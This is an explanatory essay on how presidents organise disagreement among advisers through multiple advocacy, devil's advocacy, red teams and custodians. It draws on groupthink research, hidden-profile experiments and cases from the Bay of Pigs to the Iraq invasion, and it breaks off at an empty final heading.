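# Multiple advocacy and institutionalized devil's advocacy in executive decision-making

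## Why would a leader arrange for advisers to disagree?

Multiple advocacy and devil's advocacy are two ways of organising disagreement among a leader's advisers. Under multiple advocacy, the leader hears a managed debate among advisers who hold different positions and have comparable resources for arguing them. Under devil's advocacy, the leader assigns a person or group to criticise the favoured view, whether or not they agree with it. The political scientist Alexander George proposed multiple advocacy for US presidents in 1972. Devil's advocacy is much older and takes its name from an office of the Catholic Church.

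Multiple advocacy and devil's advocacy are both meant to help with a problem every leader of a large organisation has: dependence on advice the leader cannot check. Pfiffner (2005) writes in *Presidential Decision Making* that most research on presidential advisers assumes no single person can hope to understand all the ramifications of the decisions a president faces. He quotes President Eisenhower as saying that the only way he knew to be sure of having done his best was to gather the people who each had part of the responsibility and listen to them debate.

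Suppose a hostile neighbour has moved its army up to an ally's border, and a president must respond. The defence ministry wants to send 5,000 soldiers to the ally. The other serious option is to send unarmed monitors and open talks. At the meeting, every adviser backs sending the soldiers. Their agreement is reassuring if they reached their views separately and on good evidence. But they may have talked each other into it, struck a bargain before the meeting, or never pooled what each of them knew.

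### Agreement that comes too early

The best-known account of advisers agreeing too soon is the psychologist Irving Janis's 1971 article *Groupthink*. Janis used the word for what happens when members of a close-knit group want so much to agree that they no longer look realistically at the alternatives. They stop criticising, without quite noticing it, because they have absorbed the group's norms rather than because they fear punishment.

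Janis listed eight symptoms of groupthink. Members feel invulnerable, explain away warnings, take their own morality for granted and hold crude stereotypes of the enemy. They pressure doubters, censor themselves and mistake silence for consent. Some become "mindguards", who keep unwelcome information away from the leader.

His main example was the Bay of Pigs, the failed 1961 landing in Cuba by CIA-organised exiles. Arthur Schlesinger, an aide to President Kennedy, objected strongly to the plan in a memorandum but said little at the meetings. The president's brother Robert took him aside at a birthday party and told him not to press his objections any further. Kennedy asked more sceptical questions than anyone, but he let the CIA's men rebut each doubt on the spot and never asked whether anybody else shared it. When he went round the table for votes at the most important meeting, he did not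 call on Schlesinger.

Janis's theory of groupthink has done badly in tests. Esser (1998), in *Alive and Well after 25 Years*, found hundreds of publications citing groupthink but only tens of empirical studies, most of which gave it only partial support. Aldag (2022), in *Groupthink*, is more critical. He reports that when Won-Woo Park tested 23 of the model's predictions in 2000, two results matched what Janis would have expected and seven went significantly the other way. In one test that Aldag cites, cohesion was associated with less self-censorship and more dissent, so close-knit groups do not seem to be the problem.

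The narrower claim that people in groups often agree before they have examined the alternatives still holds. Aldag readily accepts it and points out that psychologists had shown it long before Janis. The case for organised dissent depends only on this claim, not on the eight symptoms occurring together or on friendship among advisers being dangerous.

### What goes missing on the way up

In the Cuban case, three officials outside Kennedy's circle had learned of the plan and objected, and Secretary of State Dean Rusk did not pass their objections on. Janis counts this as mindguarding, though it has little to do with group feeling. Anyone in the middle of a hierarchy can do the same thing. Researchers call it information filtering when subordinates decide what their superiors hear.

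Economists have argued that middle managers should send more ideas upward when there are more layers of management, because they can risk forwarding a doubtful idea if they know someone above will check it again. Psychologists predicted the reverse. Reitzig and Maciejovsky (2015), in *Corporate hierarchy and vertical information flow inside the firm*, tested both predictions. Among roughly 10,000 assessments of proposed innovations at a large consumer goods company, they found instances in which managers sent up fewer ideas the steeper the hierarchy. In a laboratory study that followed, people held ideas back mainly because they believed their effort gave them no control over the final result. Fear of criticism for forwarding a bad idea played a minor part.

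This finding is about product ideas and may not apply to war warnings. If it does, a leader who promises not to punish bad news addresses only the smaller part of the problem, because advisers also have to believe that speaking up could change something.

According to *Upward communication filtering in the project management environment*, an older article for project managers, laboratory experiments suggest that supervisors may miss a quarter or more of the information they should have. If each of three layers passed on three quarters of what it received, the person at the top would get about 42% of the original information (0.75 × 0.75 × 0.75).

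Officials also filter disagreements. In George's account, as summarised by Renshon and Renshon (2008) in *The Theory and Practice of Foreign Policy Decision Making*, departments want to protect their standing and dislike uncertainty, so they have reason to bargain with one another before they go to the president. The president then sees fewer options and faces a group that has already committed itself. In the border case, the foreign ministry might have dropped its support for monitors in exchange for control of the later peace talks. The president would then receive unanimous advice without learning that the departments had disagreed.

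### Facts that nobody puts together

Even if no one in a group is afraid, ambitious or eager to please, the group can still go wrong because of how information is distributed among its members. Psychologists study this with a task called a hidden profile, in which members can find the best answer only by pooling facts that each holds alone. *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making* (Stasser and Titus, 1985) explains it with a small example that fits the border case well.

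Suppose three advisers must choose between monitors and soldiers. Eleven equally weighty facts bear on the choice, seven favouring monitors and four favouring soldiers. All three advisers know the four facts for soldiers and the same one fact for monitors. Each also knows two facts for monitors that the others do not. Each adviser therefore arrives at the meeting favouring soldiers, by four facts to three, even though the facts they hold together favour monitors by seven to four.

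Discussion does not reliably fix this, because a fact that three people know has three chances of coming up and a fact that one person knows has one. If each adviser has a 30% chance of mentioning any given fact he or she knows, a fact known to all three comes up with probability 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, and a fact known to one comes up 30% of the time. On average, 2.6 facts in favor of soldiers and 2.5 in favor of monitors will come up. These averages do not allow for a second bias that Stasser and Titus describe, people's tendency to recall and offer the facts that support what they already prefer.

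In their experiment, four-person groups of students chose among three candidates for student body president, one of whom clearly had more good qualities than the other two. When every member had read all the information, 83% of groups picked the best candidate. When the researchers split the same information among the members, 18% did. The result has held up in newer versions of the task. Córdova, Chiang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making*, had groups of three choose a job candidate by online chat. Only 32.6% of the groups that worked unaided unanimously chose the right candidate. On average, these groups shared 1.7 of the six facts about that candidate that members held privately, even though everyone would earn a bonus for a correct unanimous choice.

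A 1985 experiment by Stasser and Titus suggests that disagreement alone may not lead a group to the best choice. In some groups, they arranged the facts so that members would arrive split between the two weaker candidates. They expected this disagreement to draw out more information and help the best candidate, but it did not. The seven groups that chose the best candidate when information was split among members all happened to include at least two people who had favoured that candidate from the start.

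### Six ways to organise an objection

Back to the president, who now distrusts the unanimous advice to send soldiers and has several ways of getting it challenged.

The simplest arrangement is devil's advocacy, in which the president tells the legal adviser to attack the plan. The adviser may privately like the plan, and can point out that the soldiers have no supply route without saying what to do instead. Janis recommended that at least one member play this part whenever a group weighs its options, testing the majority's case as a good lawyer tests the other side's witnesses. The job can last for one meeting or become permanent, as in the office that Israel's military intelligence set up after the 1973 war. A standing procedure or office that tests an intelligence service's main judgments is called a challenge mechanism.

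Dialectical inquiry involves more than devil's advocacy because a second team must build a complete plan on the opposite assumption. The plan to send soldiers assumes that the neighbour is bluffing and will back down when it meets resistance. The second team assumes that the neighbour is frightened and will see the soldiers as an invasion force, so it might propose a monitored pullback by both sides. The president hears both plans and can see which belief about the neighbour the choice depends on.

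In multiple advocacy, the leader looks for advisers who already disagree. The defence minister might argue for soldiers, the foreign minister for monitors and the finance minister for sanctions, because each believes in that option. George (1972), in *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, held that the leader must ensure that the range of interesting options has advocates and must compensate for differences in their resources. A custodian, an official who does not argue for any policy, keeps the debate balanced. Renshon and Renshon distinguish the devil's advocate, which is a role, from multiple advocacy, which is a whole structure for making decisions.

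A red team is a group that attacks a plan or an estimate, or thinks as the adversary would. Here, a few officers might play the neighbour's general staff and work out how to cut off the 5,000 soldiers. The Pentagon's "murder board" is a close relative. Renshon and Renshon describe it as a panel of experienced officers who go through the plan for an important mission looking for enough flaws to kill it. For the sake of secrecy, the planners of the 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran did without one, and the official inquiry named the lack of independent review as a possible cause of the failure. ("Red teaming" an AI model, which means testing it for faults, is a different use of the term.)

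The president could also use competing analytic teams, giving two groups of analysts the same reports and asking each separately whether the neighbour will invade. No one is told to object. If the teams reach different answers, the president learns that the evidence allows more than one reading. Janis proposed something similar for policy, with several outside groups working on one question under different leaders.

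Finally, a diplomat in the ally's capital may be sure that the soldiers will start a war. A channel for sincere dissent lets the diplomat write to the top without going through superiors who disagree. Sincere dissent, which psychologists often call "authentic dissent", comes from someone who believes the objection, while assigned dissent comes from someone whose role requires it. The channel will go unused if no one disagrees, or if those who disagree think nobody reads what they send.

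| Arrangement | Who objects | Do they believe the objection? | Must they offer an alternative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's advocacy | A person, group or office with that job | Not necessarily | No |
| Dialectical inquiry | A team assigned to the rival plan | Not necessarily | Yes, a full plan built on opposite assumptions |
| Multiple advocacy | Advisers who hold different positions | Yes | Yes, each argues for an option |
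| Red team | A group told to attack the plan or play the adversary | Not necessarily | No |
| Competing analytic teams | Either team, if its answer differs | Usually | Yes, a rival estimate or plan |
| Channel for sincere dissent | Anyone who disagrees | Yes | No |

These arrangements do not all address the same problem. A devil's advocate from inside the president's circle can interrupt a hasty agreement, but has read the same briefings as everyone else and may have no new facts to add. Multiple advocacy should do better when the facts that point to the best option are scattered among different people (a hidden profile). According to *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, the advocates come from different parts of the organisation or, where necessary, from outside it, so they are likely to know different things. Advocates who offer only the facts that suit their own side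 also do less harm when every option has an advocate.

Janis warned that arranging for advisers to disagree can lead to long debates in the middle of a crisis, hurt feelings, and leaks when outside groups join in. George returned to the subject with Eric Stern in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, which treats destructive conflict among advisers as a danger equal to too much conformity.

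### Better process, better decision, better outcome

People who say that organised dissent "works" may mean that it led to a better process, a better decision or a good outcome. In a better process, the leader hears more options and more of the relevant facts. In a better decision, the leader chooses the option that the available evidence favours.

Renshon and Renshon point out that a good result is neither necessary nor sufficient for a good decision. Suppose that, on all the information anyone could have had, monitors had an 80 per cent chance of keeping the peace on a border and soldiers had a 50 per cent chance. One president hears a full debate and sends monitors, but war breaks out anyway. Another listens only to the defence ministry and sends soldiers, and the neighbouring country withdraws. Historians will probably prefer the second president, who consulted poorly and made the worse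 choice but was lucky. A third president might hear the same full debate and still send soldiers, and a fourth might send monitors out of habit without consulting anyone. Renshon and Renshon also cite George's later view that a sound decision does not always require a thorough search through the options.

Outcomes are a very weak test of a decision process because luck affects them so much. Even if a better process raised the chance of peace from five in ten to eight in ten, a researcher would need about forty comparable crises handled each way to have a good chance of distinguishing the improvement from luck. No president faces nearly that many. Judging the decision instead means working out what the evidence favoured at the time, which is hard to do fairly once the outcome is known. The hidden-profile experiments avoid this problem because Stasser and Titus wrote the information themselves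 and defined the "best" option as the one that the group's combined information supported. However, their evidence comes from students choosing among imaginary candidates.

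## How is multiple advocacy supposed to work?

Presidents rarely have to create disagreement among their advisers, because departments do different jobs and see the same crisis differently. In his 1972 article, George asked how a president could turn those conflicts into a balanced debate instead of suppressing them or leaving the departments to settle them among themselves.

### Between central control and open bargaining

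One way to deal with quarrelling departments is to take the work away from them. President Nixon had recently done something like this. He and his adviser Henry Kissinger made the National Security Council's staff the main place for reviewing options. (The council is the body through which senior officials advise the president on foreign and defence policy.)

Central control can raise questions that departments would rather avoid. George cites the political scientist I. M. Destler on Nixon's decision to give up biological weapons. Only the Army really wanted them, but the question had never reached the president because neither the secretary of defence nor the secretary of state would accept the political consequences of recommending a change. A formal study ordered by the White House helped bring about a decision.

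George worried that executives use central management to discourage or neutralise disagreement. A small staff that frames the options has a lot of control over which objections the president hears. George also cites several writers who complained of "straw man" options, weak alternatives that officials list to make the one they favour look good.

The opposite approach is to let the departments settle policy by competing with one another. Charles Lindblom, a theorist of policy making, had defended a version of this that he called "partisan mutual adjustment", in which many parties pursue their own aims and adapt to one another's moves, and policy emerges without anyone planning it. But the departments with the most bargaining power do not necessarily have the best information, as the defence analyst Henry Rowen argued in a passage George quotes. In the border case, the defence ministry might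 win because it has a bigger budget and more friends in parliament, even if the foreign ministry understands the neighbour better.

George called multiple advocacy a "mixed system" because it combines parts of both approaches. Departments keep their rivalries and their separate sources of knowledge, but the chief executive manages the debate and makes the decision.

George wanted one person to decide because he thought a leader who listened first might keep the benefits of conflict without the deadlock. He discusses an experiment in which Joseph Bower set up 58 imitation budget committees, each with three Harvard business students. Members shared the same goals in only some of the committees, and they had to decide unanimously or by majority. Bower recognised that severe conflict could keep a group from agreeing at all, but he had not tested committees in which a leader made the decision.

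### The president, the advocates and the custodian

In George's system, the president acts as a magistrate who hears the opposing arguments, asks questions and then chooses. Dean Acheson, Truman's secretary of state, praised Truman for running council meetings rather like a law court. George points out that the arrangement suited Acheson, because Truman relied on his knowledge of foreign affairs. Acheson had less influence in the informal debates that Kennedy held during the Cuban missile crisis, and was much less happy with them.

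The advocates argue for the rival options, and the custodian keeps their debate fair. George assigned the custodian's role to the president's special assistant for national security affairs, now usually called the national security adviser.

Putting rival advisers in a room is not enough. George set three conditions:

- The advocates must not be seriously unequal in the resources they need to make their case.
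- Someone at the presidential level must take part, to supervise the debate and correct it.
- There must be enough time for real argument.

Some of the resources are intellectual: competence on the subject, information, and analysts. Others are bureaucratic, such as rank, skill at bargaining and persuasion, and access to the president. George also includes responsibility for carrying out a policy, which gives a department more say in choosing it, and allies in Congress or the press, who can help an official put pressure on colleagues. He wanted presidents to consider all these resources when they staff a committee, since a junior official facing another department's best negotiator would not be much of an advocate.

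Multiple advocacy takes time, which is scarce in a crisis. George accepted that short, stressful crises strain the process even as they make it more important to examine the options from many sides. Roger Hilsman, writing about foreign-policy making in 1959, had included the proviso that circumstances not require speed.

### Nine ways the process can fail

George worked out what the custodian should watch for by studying American decisions about commitment, intervention and escalation. He counted something as a "malfunction" when the process failed to do part of the work of a rational decision, which means finding information and options, analysing them, and choosing. He listed nine:

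1. The president and the advisers agree too readily on what the problem is and what to do about it. In 1965 President Johnson's circle quickly came to see a revolt in the Dominican Republic as a possible communist takeover, and he sent in troops.
2. The advisers disagree, but over too narrow a range of options. Johnson's advisers argued in 1964 and 1965 about how to use force in Vietnam much more than about whether to leave.
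3. Nobody speaks for an unpopular option. When North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, Truman's advisers saw an act of aggression that the United States had to resist, and no one argued for staying out.
4. The advisers settle their differences in private and bring the president a unanimous recommendation. Johnson nearly faced this over the multilateral force, a proposed fleet of nuclear-armed ships with crews from several NATO countries, until his national security adviser, McGeorge Bundy, stepped in.
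5. The advisers privately agree that the president must face a hard decision, but nobody tells him. In November 1950 they feared that General MacArthur's advance through North Korea would bring China into the war, and none of them asked Truman to change the general's orders.
6. The president depends on a single channel of information. Washington made no deliberate attempt to find another source on the Dominican revolt until 29 April 1965, after Johnson had decided to intervene openly.
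7. Only the people who favour a plan have tested its assumptions. At the Bay of Pigs, the CIA was both the author of the plan and the main judge of whether it would work.
8. An adviser objects, and the president does not ask a qualified group to look into the objection. Kennedy deepened the American commitment to Vietnam in 1961 despite warnings that nobody had properly examined.
9. The president takes comfort from a consensus without finding out how firm it is or how the advisers reached it. Kennedy did this at the Bay of Pigs.

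George's main example of a debate that went well is Indochina in 1954. Admiral Radford, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, proposed air strikes to relieve a besieged French garrison. General Ridgway, the Army's chief of staff, strongly opposed intervention, and President Eisenhower decided against it. George calls the advocacy in this case "unusually vigorous and effective", but he concedes that the government knew remarkably little about the situation and that none of the advocates had an adequate analysis. Ridgway's detailed study seems to have arrived formally only after Eisenhower had decided. A good debate can therefore bring out everything the advisers know and still leave a president without facts that none of them has.

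The Korean case from November 1950 is less clear than the list suggests. George took it from the political scientist Richard Neustadt, whose account Acheson and the Army's former chief of staff later qualified. Another scholar, David McLellan, found that by 21 November Acheson was fairly optimistic about MacArthur's chances. George replied that Chinese troops had broken off contact after 9 November and that the fear in Washington had faded as the quiet continued. That is plausible, but if so, the advisers were mistaken by late November rather than silent, and asking for their honest opinions would only have reassured Truman.

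George admitted that his evidence came from a special but very important class of decisions. He also worked backwards from known outcomes. His list is a good guide to what can go wrong, but it does not show how often each failure happens or how often a president's decision turns out well despite it.

### What the custodian can do

George restated the system in a 1980 book, *Presidential Decisionmaking in Foreign Policy*, and gave the custodian six tasks. Burke (2024), in *The National Security Advisor and Staff*, lists them:

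- balance the resources of the people taking part
- strengthen the weaker advocates
- bring in new advisers to argue for unpopular options
- set up new channels of information, so that nobody depends on just one
- arrange independent evaluation of options and the premises behind them, when necessary
- watch the whole process for malfunctions and correct them

Most of the tasks address a particular failure. For example, new advisers help when no one is arguing for an option, and independent evaluation helps when only a plan's supporters have checked it. The sixth task is the vaguest, and it has to cover the failures that are hardest for the president to see, such as a private deal between departments.

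The case for extra channels of information rests on an idea from engineering. George cites Martin Landau, a scholar of public administration, who argued that overlap between agencies is not always wasteful, because duplicated parts can make a system more reliable than any one of them. If an embassy and a second source each miss one important development in five, and their mistakes are independent, both will miss only one in 25. The gain shrinks if they rely on the same informants, so the custodian should care more about where a second source gets its information than about simply having a second source.

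### One decision, from first memo to choice

Go back to the president whose ally has a hostile army on its border, and suppose this government has a custodian.

On Monday the defence ministry sends up a memo recommending 5,000 soldiers. The memo assumes that the neighbour is bluffing and relies on satellite photographs that only the defence ministry has. Forty of the ministry's analysts worked on it, while the foreign ministry, which prefers monitors and talks, has three people covering the region. The custodian gets the president to order the defence ministry to share the photographs, and lends the foreign ministry four analysts.

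The finance minister is ready to argue for sanctions, but nobody wants to argue for waiting because it sounds weak. The custodian finds a retired ambassador who really believes the neighbour's army will go home if left alone, and gives her an office and the same papers as the others. The custodian also asks the embassy in the neighbour's capital to report directly to the president's staff, so that not all information comes through the defence ministry.

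On Wednesday the custodian hears that the foreign ministry is about to give up the monitors in exchange for control of the peace talks. The custodian tells the president about the deal and asks the foreign minister to present the case for monitors anyway.

Meanwhile, three analysts who have no stake in the plan examine the claim that the neighbour is bluffing. They notice in the photographs that its army has been laying mines on its own side of the border. An army that was about to attack, or that wanted to look as if it was, would probably not mine its own route forward. The mines suggest that the neighbour is afraid of being invaded.

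By Friday everyone has the others' papers. At the meeting on Monday the defence minister points out that unarmed monitors could become hostages if fighting starts, and the foreign minister has no good answer for the first two days. The retired ambassador admits that she cannot say how long the president would have to wait. The president asks how the neighbour would interpret the arrival of 5,000 soldiers if it already fears an invasion, and the defence minister's answer is weak. The president decides to send monitors, open talks, and keep the soldiers on ships two days away.

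Nobody proposed that combination on the first Monday. It came from a fact in the defence ministry's own photographs and an objection from the side that lost the main argument. The custodian never told the president which option to choose. But the process took a week, and if the neighbour had crossed the border on Thursday, the president would have had to decide with the work half done.

### Why not just appoint a devil's advocate?

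Alexander George thought devil's advocacy, such as the president telling one official to spend an afternoon attacking the defence ministry's memo, was a weak substitute for multiple advocacy. He cites former official James Thomson's "sobering" account of the "domestication" of devil's advocates in Vietnam policy making, and notes that Johnson's press secretary, George Reedy, also firmly discounted their value. The best-known devil's advocate on Vietnam was George Ball, the under secretary of state who argued against escalation.

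In the border case, a sharp devil's advocate might well have questioned whether the neighbour was bluffing, but one person with no staff and without the photographs would have had no evidence to counter forty analysts. The devil's advocate would probably not have known about the deal over the peace talks, and the defence minister could have dismissed the criticism as part of the advocate's job. Judged against George's list, a lone critic is most useful when a group has agreed too fast or nobody will defend an unpopular option. One is much less useful when the president has only one source of information or the departments have made a private bargain.

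Thirty years later, in *Harnessing Conflict in Foreign Policy Making*, George and Eric Stern judged that devil's advocacy helps somewhat against conformity but is very difficult to put into practice.

### Why the custodian should stay out of the argument

George held that the custodian should not also advise the president on policy, publicly defend existing policies, guard the president's personal power, or carry out decisions.

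Each of these jobs gives the custodian a reason to tilt the debate. A custodian who wants to send soldiers will not look hard for a good advocate for sending monitors instead. One who has just defended a policy on television will be reluctant to reopen it, and one who worries about the president's standing may keep an embarrassing option off the table. A custodian who runs an operation also becomes a main source of information about how well it is going.

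George saw the problem in Bundy, who served Kennedy and Johnson. Burke reports that in the secret recordings of the Cuban missile crisis, Bundy mostly gives his own views rather than testing other people's. He urged Johnson to look harder at the options in Vietnam, but his memos sometimes favoured the courses he preferred, and he became a leading public defender of the war. During the Dominican crisis, Johnson sent him as an intermediary between the contending parties. According to a very critical source that George cites, Bundy favoured the intervention there, which would have made it difficult for him to protect the president's other options.

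The multilateral force is a more awkward example for George. Bundy did what a custodian should do when he intervened to give Johnson a choice that the plan's supporters had nearly closed off. Yet some accounts that George cites say Bundy secretly opposed the force and had been waiting for a chance to act against it. If these accounts are right, Johnson got a better debate because his custodian had a policy preference of his own.

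Under Eisenhower the job had been closer to George's ideal. Robert Cutler, a Boston banker, ran the process, and he and most of his successors under Eisenhower were neither experts in foreign affairs nor rivals to the cabinet. Burke finds that every national security adviser since Eisenhower's time has argued for policies in one way or another. He quotes the Brookings Institution's oral history of the office, which says that presidents want an adviser who will both manage the debate and take part in it. *In the Shadow of the Oval Office* (Daalder and Destler, 2009) describes the resulting strain on advisers, who have to counsel the president in confidence while keeping a reputation for fairness among the officials competing to influence the president.

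Former national security advisers tend to think that the same person can both broker and advise. Brent Scowcroft, who served Presidents Ford and George H. W. Bush, told Burke that the other members of the council must first trust the adviser to present their views honestly. They will then expect the adviser to have views too, as long as this does not put their own at a disadvantage. Anthony Lake, who served President Clinton, added that the others must know what the adviser thinks, so that nothing surprises them. Pfiffner's definition of a "neutral broker" also allows the broker to give advice.

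In *The multiple advocacy strategy and the role of the custodian*, Moens studied four decisions from President Carter's first two years and found that when the advisers already agreed, George's system did not produce a range of options, and the custodian could improve the debate by joining it. Moens thought this should remain the exception. One reason for caution is that, according to the official *History of the National Security Council, 1947-1997*, the national security adviser's role under Carter as a public advocate rather than a custodian worsened already difficult relations with the State Department.

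George's ban on the custodian giving advice was probably too strict. If an option has no advocate and there is no time to find one, a custodian who argues for it openly does less harm than one who lets it go unconsidered. Private advice is harder to defend because the other advisers cannot answer an argument they have not heard.

### Destler's objections

Destler (1972), in *Comment*, complained that George had carefully defined the custodian's role but paid very little attention to how the custodian would get enough leverage to play it. Cutler's example did not reassure him. Cutler had a clear and limited job but seems to have had far less influence than George's custodian would need.

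George's own account of resources strengthens this objection. Officials gain influence by having the president's trust, by carrying out policy and by finding allies outside the executive branch. George barred the custodian from carrying out policy and from speaking publicly for it, so the custodian has little except the president's trust. In the border case, the defence minister gives up the photographs only because the president orders it. If the president had been too busy, or had not wanted to annoy the minister, the custodian could only have asked again.

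Destler also noted that open debate can strain a president's relations with his advisers. He quotes Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy's aide, as saying that a president who chooses between conflicting advice is also choosing between advisers. Some gain recognition and others are rebuffed, so a president will be slow to overrule a cabinet officer who has staked his prestige on a position. In the border example, the private deal would have avoided this problem for both of them, but when the president chooses monitors after an open debate, the defence minister loses in front of his rivals, and the president then needs him to provide the ships.

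Decisions also have to be carried out. Destler quotes Kissinger's remark that only an outsider believes officials consistently follow a presidential order, and that he had to spend considerable time making sure they did. *National Security Advice to U.S. Presidents* (Destler, 1977) extends this point and criticizes reform proposals for tending to treat the president as a decision-maker and neglect how decisions are executed. For that reason, Destler thought the secretary of state should have primacy over the other advisers. A separate White House assistant, perhaps of lower rank than before, would protect the president's freedom to decide.

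The American Political Science Review (1972) printed a rejoinder by George after Destler's comment. George's article and his 1980 book also contain material for a defence, which is strongest on execution. George recognised that a good decision can fail if the people who must carry it out do not accept it. He agreed with the psychologist Victor Vroom that quality should weigh heavily in strategic decisions that a leader cannot reverse. A president has good reason to put up with an offended minister for the sake of a better choice when deciding whether to go to war, but may not when deciding on next year's aid budget. For most routine business, Destler has the stronger argument.

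George's work offers much less on leverage. The six tasks in the 1980 book describe what a custodian should do with power, but not where that power comes from. The only real source is George's condition that someone at the presidential level supervise the debate, which in practice means a president who will back the custodian against a strong minister. But a president already willing to overrule the defence minister to hear the other side is not the one who most needs a custodian, though George could fairly reply that no advisory system works without the president's support.

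Mitchell objects in *Building Effective Advisory System* that recommending multiple advocacy means expecting presidents to adapt to a system that may not suit the way they think. In the cases he examined, presidents rarely changed their advisory system once they had set it up.

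## Did presidents who heard balanced debate decide better?

The evidence on George's system comes from history, because no one can randomly assign presidents to hear a balanced debate or go without one. Some scholars compare a few decisions in detail. Others score dozens of decisions for the quality of the process and check whether better processes led to better results. On the whole they did, but it is hard to tell how much the debate contributed.

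### Eisenhower and Johnson on Vietnam

In 1954 Eisenhower decided not to send American forces to stop a communist victory in Vietnam. In 1965 Johnson faced a similar choice and sent them in large numbers. John Burke, Fred Greenstein and two colleagues compared the decisions in *How Presidents Test Reality* (1989). As Pfiffner summarises the book, Eisenhower organised his meetings to bring out conflicting views and deal with them openly, while Johnson tended to narrow his options and discourage debate. John McCone, the director of the CIA, wrote in a memorandum that Johnson "wanted no more divisions of opinion, no more bickering". George Ball went on objecting, but Burke and his colleagues concluded that Johnson's approach made advisers less open with one another.

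The situations behind the Vietnam decisions of 1954 and 1965 were less alike than they look, although supporters of multiple advocacy would choose this comparison. In 1954 the French were fighting the war, and Eisenhower could decline to join. By 1965 more than 20,000 American military personnel were already in South Vietnam, whose government was close to collapse, so avoiding the war would have meant withdrawing them. Eisenhower had also commanded armies and could judge a general's promises for himself. Haney (2005), in *Foreign-Policy Advising*, reports that Burke and Greenstein themselves gave weight to each president's style, the political climate and the way he organised his advisers. Two decisions are too few to separate the effects of these three factors.

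The verdict also depends on how long a period the historian considers. After staying out of the French war, Eisenhower backed a new anti-communist government in South Vietnam, and Johnson inherited that commitment. The 1954 decision looks very good if the only test is whether American troops went in that year, but rather less good if later events count too.

### Kennedy's two Cuban decisions

Comparing two decisions by the same president removes some of these differences. Kennedy approved the Bay of Pigs landing in April 1961 after letting the CIA defend its own plan. In October 1962, when American spy planes found Soviet nuclear missiles in Cuba, he consulted many of the same people differently. He stayed away from some meetings so that they would talk more freely. They split into groups, which wrote rival plans for a blockade and an air strike and criticised each other's work. Kennedy chose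 the blockade, and the Soviet Union withdrew the missiles. Janis used the missile crisis as one of his two main examples of a group avoiding groupthink.

The psychologist Clark McCauley interpreted the same crisis differently in 1989, dividing it into two decisions, according to Esser's summary. The advisers first agreed quickly that the missiles called for a tough military response, and McCauley thinks groupthink contributed to this. They then carefully considered what form the response should take. On this reading, the debate that Janis admired began after the group had dropped the option of relying on diplomacy alone, which is one of the failures on George's list.

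The end of the crisis does not fit the model either. On 27 October Kennedy met with a handful of advisers, and they agreed to promise Moscow privately that American missiles would leave Turkey. The promise was part of the bargain that ended the crisis, and they kept it from the rest of the group.

In the Cuban missile crisis, debate probably helped most by delaying an air strike that several advisers had favoured at the start. This supports the case for organised disagreement, although the advisers did not know the most important fact, that Soviet troops in Cuba already had short-range nuclear weapons. Kennedy had also been in office eighteen months longer than at the Bay of Pigs and had that humiliating failure to learn from, so debate alone may not explain why he handled the two crises differently.

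### Brzezinski's change of role under Carter

President Carter's first two years come closer than most to a trial of George's system. Moens (1990), in *Foreign Policy Under Carter*, follows four decisions involving Carter, his national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, Secretary of State Cyrus Vance and Secretary of Defense Harold Brown:

| Decision | When | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| "Deep cuts" proposals in the SALT II nuclear arms talks | Early 1977 | Moscow rejected them |
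| Response to the Ogaden war between Somalia and Ethiopia | 1977–78 | The United States kept its forces out |
| Full diplomatic relations with China | 1978 | Agreed in December |
| Response to the revolution against the Shah of Iran | 1978–79 | The Shah fell |

Over these two years Brzezinski went from brokering other people's advice to arguing for his own. George would have expected that change alone to ruin the debate. Moens thinks George was stricter than necessary about keeping the custodian out of diplomacy and public speaking. He attributes the breakdown to Brzezinski's disregard for the free flow of information and the open participation of the other advisers. During the Iranian revolution, for instance, Brzezinski dealt with Tehran through the Shah's ambassador in Washington, outside the State Department's channels.

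Moens usefully distinguishes opinionated custodians, who are a nuisance, from those who control the information and can end the debate without anyone noticing. If Brzezinski receives a message from Tehran that Vance never sees, Carter may not realise that half the argument is missing.

The results did not match the quality of the process. The deep cuts proposal failed at the beginning of the period, when Brzezinski was closest to a broker's role. The opening to China, which he pushed hard and the White House negotiated in great secrecy, usually counts among Carter's successes. The secrecy may even have helped, since it gave opponents in Congress little chance to organise. Four decisions are too few to prove anything about outcomes, and Moens himself called for more cases, but they are better evidence of how balanced debate decays.

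Moens's remedies are mostly for the president. In Moens's view, Carter should have chosen advisers with a reasonable range of opinion and insisted on hearing every policy dispute among them. Much of this work comes before the first meeting, when no custodian is yet in office.

### Ford's economists and Bush's war

The longest-running example of multiple advocacy comes from economic policy. President Ford set up the Economic Policy Board in 1974 to bring together his main economic officials. In *Presidential Decision Making* (1980), Roger Porter used the board to illustrate multiple advocacy, which he contrasted with centralised management and with "adhocracy", in which the president hands out tasks case by case and has few regular channels.

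Ford's Economic Policy Board matters because the same people met week after week on subjects such as taxes and trade. George had built his case on decisions about war, and his critic Destler doubted that open argument was worth its drawbacks in ordinary business. The board's work suggests that those drawbacks are tolerable, perhaps because officials who will need each other's support next month have a reason to argue fairly. But Porter had been the board's executive secretary, so he was assessing a process he had helped to run. The American economy of the mid-1970s is no measure of the board's quality either, because it depended on a great deal besides Ford's advisers.

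President George W. Bush's decision to invade Iraq in 2003 is the usual contrasting example. Pfiffner lists people who disagreed with Bush, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, many professional army officers, and Brent Scowcroft and James Baker, two of his father's closest advisers, who objected in public. Bush overcame their opposition within about a year. Pfiffner credits his political will and skill, and thinks a different president would have been much less likely to go to war.

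Andrew Rudalevige, in an article that Pfiffner summarises, concluded that Bush's advisory system did well at presenting a united front and selling his priorities, but less well at giving him the full range of information about Iraq. Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow were harsher in their 2010 book *Groupthink versus High-Quality Decision Making in International Relations*, calling Bush's group "unsystematic, warring, biased, and cloistered away", according to a review by Fulton (2010).

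Bush's advisers fought a good deal, which makes it hard to blame the invasion of Iraq on too much agreement. But they lacked a process that made the two sides answer each other, with the evidence in front of them, before the president made up his mind. According to several accounts that Pfiffner cites, deposing Saddam Hussein was a major goal for Bush well before the invasion. If so, a custodian might have organised an excellent debate about how to invade and still had trouble reopening the question of whether to invade.

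### Scoring crises by the dozen

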